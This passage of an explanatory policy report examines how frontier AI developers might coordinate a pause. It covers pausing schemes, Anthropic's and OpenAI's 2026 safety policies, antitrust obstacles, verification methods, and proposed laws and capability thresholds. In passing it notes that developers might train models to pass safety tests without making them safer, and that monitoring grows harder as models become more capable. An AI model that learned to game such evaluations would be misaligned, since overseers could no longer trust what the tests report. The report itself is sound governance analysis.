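| Pausing agreement | The other developers, under a contract with penalties | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
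| Required pausing | A regulator that can issue fines | The regulator | Laws take time, and developers may lobby to weaken them |

They would prefer any of the other options to voluntary pausing. They think the mutual auditor best balances what would help with what companies might accept, but that the law should eventually require pauses.

Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign a binding agreement, since a pause could cost a company billions of dollars. A company that is behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up, and one that is ahead might do it to hold the others back. Developers might train models to pass the tests without making them safer. They might also spend the pause improving their methods on small models, then make a sudden jump when it ended. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence for the benefits, and argue for them on plausibility.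 *Response to Coordinated Pausing*, a post on LessWrong, adds that developers afraid of falling behind would need a much clearer explanation of why a pause is worth the cost.

In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities in their own models. Far fewer people have considered whether a lab should stop because of another lab's model.

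### What exists in 2026

As far as the public record shows, frontier developers are not in a coordinated pause. In November, OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards, which would make little sense if such a pause were in force.

Some parts of such an agreement already exist. AISI tests models from more than one company, as a mutual auditor would, but it can't order anyone to stop. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised to admit some too, but neither company has agreed to be bound by a finding at the other. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Alaga and Schuett also suggested that the Forum make a pausing commitment a condition of membership, but there is no sign that it has.

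### Company policies that work the other way

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules that allow for what their rivals do, and in some cases this lets them hold back less.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new rules, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better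 one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and keeps the change. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. But it has also adopted what it calls competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises to stay in line with those recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

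People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by a member of Anthropic's staff who had pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions already let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The staff member concedes that people could easily have thought the pledge was binding, and that this was Anthropic's fault. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke promises people had relied on and so made coordination between labs harder. He has a point, because companies need to believe each other's promises for a coordinated pause to work. But Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and it has since slowed its training twice, though no pledge required it.

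OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, have contained a similar clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks really have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions come from the April 2025 version, and OpenAI has tightened other parts of its rules since the summer of 2026.

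OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is the only commitment by a frontier developer to stop because a rival is ahead, and it would remove much of the reason to race. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and was close enough. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in June that "powerful AI" could arrive within one or two years, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI has shown no sign of treating Anthropic as a project it should help.

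Conditional promises can spread restraint, because a company that has promised to match a rival's shutdown should stop when the rival does. But a company whose promise has an escape clause may lower its own standards after a rival releases something reckless. And if every company waits until it is confident about the others, nobody goes first. This happens in Fudenberg and Koh's model when each firm would rather stop second.

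### Anthropic's offer of June 2026

In *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay about recursive self-improvement published on June 4, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company's view that a lab pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic wrote that a useful pause needs several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others have stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

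The offer got a cool reception, according to Fudan University, and nobody took it up. OpenAI had argued that same week that elected governments, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI development. The White House had issued an order two days earlier that relied on voluntary partnerships with developers.

Anthropic's reasoning in June implies that delaying its next model alone in November would achieve little. The delay could still help if it made rivals more willing to consider a joint pause, but they would then face three obstacles.

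### Competition law

An agreement between competitors to hold back products is close to a textbook violation of competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms. A few kinds, usually including agreements to limit output, are illegal whatever the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a court could put a coordinated pause in this category.

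Arguing that an agreement to stop was made for safety might not help in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with the companies. But a lab that lost could owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

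Voluntary pausing raises little legal concern, because each lab decides alone and there is no agreement to challenge. A pausing agreement raises the most. A mutual auditor is easier to defend than a pausing agreement, since each company signs only with the auditor, though one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. The promises, notifications, checks and penalties that would make a pause believable are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

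Companies could reduce the antitrust risk without new laws. Alaga and Schuett suggest that they make commitments separately, without discussing them with each other, and let an auditor or regulator pass on news of failed tests. They warn that European competition law raises similar problems. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants them to say when a pause would get the more lenient treatment. He opposes a general exemption for AI labs, which could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. A law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds would remove most of the antitrust problem, because developers who stopped to comply with it would not be conspiring.

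In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### What an outsider could check

A lab that stops needs to know that its rivals have stopped too. Nuclear inspectors can look for missile silos, but a company can train a model out of sight in a private data centre, and better training methods leave almost nothing for inspectors to see, as Fudan University points out. Some frontier developers also work on classified military networks. No independent body yet verifies pauses, and no standard for doing so has been agreed.

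Even so, an outsider could check quite a lot with the company's cooperation.

| What an outsider could examine | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, meetings and staff | Whether the company postponed a planned run | A project the company hides |
| Reports from whistleblowers | A secret run or a skipped test | Anything that few people know about |
| Records from a cloud provider | Whether a large job is using its chips | Work in the company's own data centres |
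| Published scores on text prediction | A long stretch without progress in pretraining | Results the company withholds, and gains from later training |
| Digital fingerprints of a model's weights | Whether the model on sale is the one auditors tested | Other models in training |

Amodei's embedded evaluators would do the checking in the first row. He says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Alaga and Schuett propose giving an auditor or industry body similar powers, and suggest that cloud companies could cut off computing power during a pause. They also propose the fingerprints, which would address a real problem, since the version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined differed from the one OpenAI released.

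Someone inside a company should be able to check fairly easily that it hasn't begun one very large pretraining run, because such a run needs many people and a great deal of computing power for months. It is much harder to check that the company has stopped improving its models, since researchers can test new methods with far less computing power and some safety techniques also make models more capable. This suggests that a verifiable pause would cover large runs and allow small experiments, as Anthropic's delay does.

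Evaluators would also have to report quickly to the other companies. When OpenAI resumed training in October without announcing it, an evaluator with permission could have told Anthropic the same day.

### Developers who do not join

A pause also depends on developers who might refuse to join. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a single refusal might be enough to cause severe harm. Zuckerberg's doubts about slowing down together suggest that one of the largest American companies could refuse.

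Public pressure is the mildest way to get companies outside an agreement to stop. Alaga and Schuett expect that if several developers paused and the public knew why, even a developer that ran no tests would find it hard to continue. In 2020 such pressure worked on Amazon, which had little to lose, but not on the specialised vendors of facial recognition. Alaga and Schuett also advise participants, for competition-law reasons, not to retaliate against companies that stay out, which limits how hard they could push.

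Fudan University's analysis objects more broadly that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups develop AI and no pause could cover them all. This is true, but most are far from the frontier. In the earlier arithmetic, a third developer well behind the leaders made a joint stop harder but still rational. An agreement would mainly need to include the companies within a few months of the lead.

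Some of the relevant rivals may soon be Chinese. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought worries about China were overblown. They expected pauses to be short and US export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips. They also thought Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier language models because they feared their government's reaction. That last argument has not held up, since Moonshot and Z.ai now compete directly with American developers. The argument that pauses would be short still holds as long as the American lead is six to nine months.

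In June, Anthropic wanted labs in several countries to stop together. In September, its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan that would be easier to start. Companies in democratic countries would slow down while chip controls and protection against model theft held China back.

### Amodei's five principles

A law would deal with much of this at once, at least within one country. In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a US law that would apply only to frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a detailed summary:

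- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at launch, and would report serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them, much as large banks have supervisors on site.
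- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** Regulators could block the training or release of models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei gives no figures.

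According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the power to block models would follow a clear procedure, which Anthropic did not get when the government ordered it to restrict Fable 5 in June.

The waiting period would be a real constraint. Anthropic gave staff wide access to Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and launched Fable 5 on June 9, 105 days later. Had the rule applied from the day staff got access, they could not have used Mythos Preview to help build more capable models for the first 60 to 90 of those days. Anthropic is now trying a much shorter wait of 14 days on itself.

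But each developer's wait would begin with its own model, so one company's wait would not stop its rivals. The power to block a particular release would not stop them either if regulators used it as they did against Fable 5, when comparable models stayed on sale. The pacing principle comes closest to a coordinated pause. A lab that reached a given capability level without adequate safeguards would have to stop, and it would know that its rivals faced the same rule. Rivals below that level could keep training until they reached it, so the lab that stopped first would lose some of its lead.

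Congress would have to pass all this, and Trump, who has rejected any slowdown, could veto it.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman's essay, published a few hours after Amodei's, proposes two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people, which society could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it goes beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would concentrate on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models become more capable. The plan builds on a November 22 essay by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

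OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower figures. But labs divide text into tokens differently and test on different texts, so two labs could report different figures for equally good models. Pachocki acknowledges that comparisons between labs are difficult, UA.News reported. He also accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, according to the Greek site InfoCom, which cited TechCrunch. A developer could therefore stay below a perplexity threshold while making its models much more capable in other ways.

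Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that careful companies don't lose ground to careless ones, which is also the purpose of a coordinated pause. They don't say who would enforce the standards, what part governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke them. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. If the companies worked out those details among themselves, they would face the competition-law problem again.

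### Whether such rules would protect the leaders

Critics most often object that rules proposed by leading companies would protect those companies. David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules of its industry to keep out competitors. After the June offer, he said Anthropic wanted to suppress cheaper open-source models. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether the company hoped to freeze the market while it was in a strong position. Audits and risk assessments also take a larger share of a small company's income than of a big company's.

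Anthropic's main answer is to exempt small companies. The Decoder reported that the framework Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The exemption protects start-ups, but a challenger would face the rules just as it became large enough to threaten the leaders.

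The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, according to UA.News, that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and many of them distrust the industry. Amodei also says that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that following it should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection might want the opposite on both points. Lobbying by his company, Anthropic, has been less clear. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting leaked, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise the bill, including how it dealt with state laws.

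Other critics think the proposals would not restrict the leaders enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that AI safety experts said Amodei's rules would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Greg Casar again called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

The objection that the rules would favour incumbents applies to some of them more than others. Audits and paperwork would favour companies that can easily afford them. A waiting period for much more capable models, and thresholds that the leader reaches first, would burden the leader most and give its rivals time to catch up. If Congress required audits but dropped the waiting period and the thresholds, the leading companies would get the rules that suit them best, and no developer would have to stop because another had.
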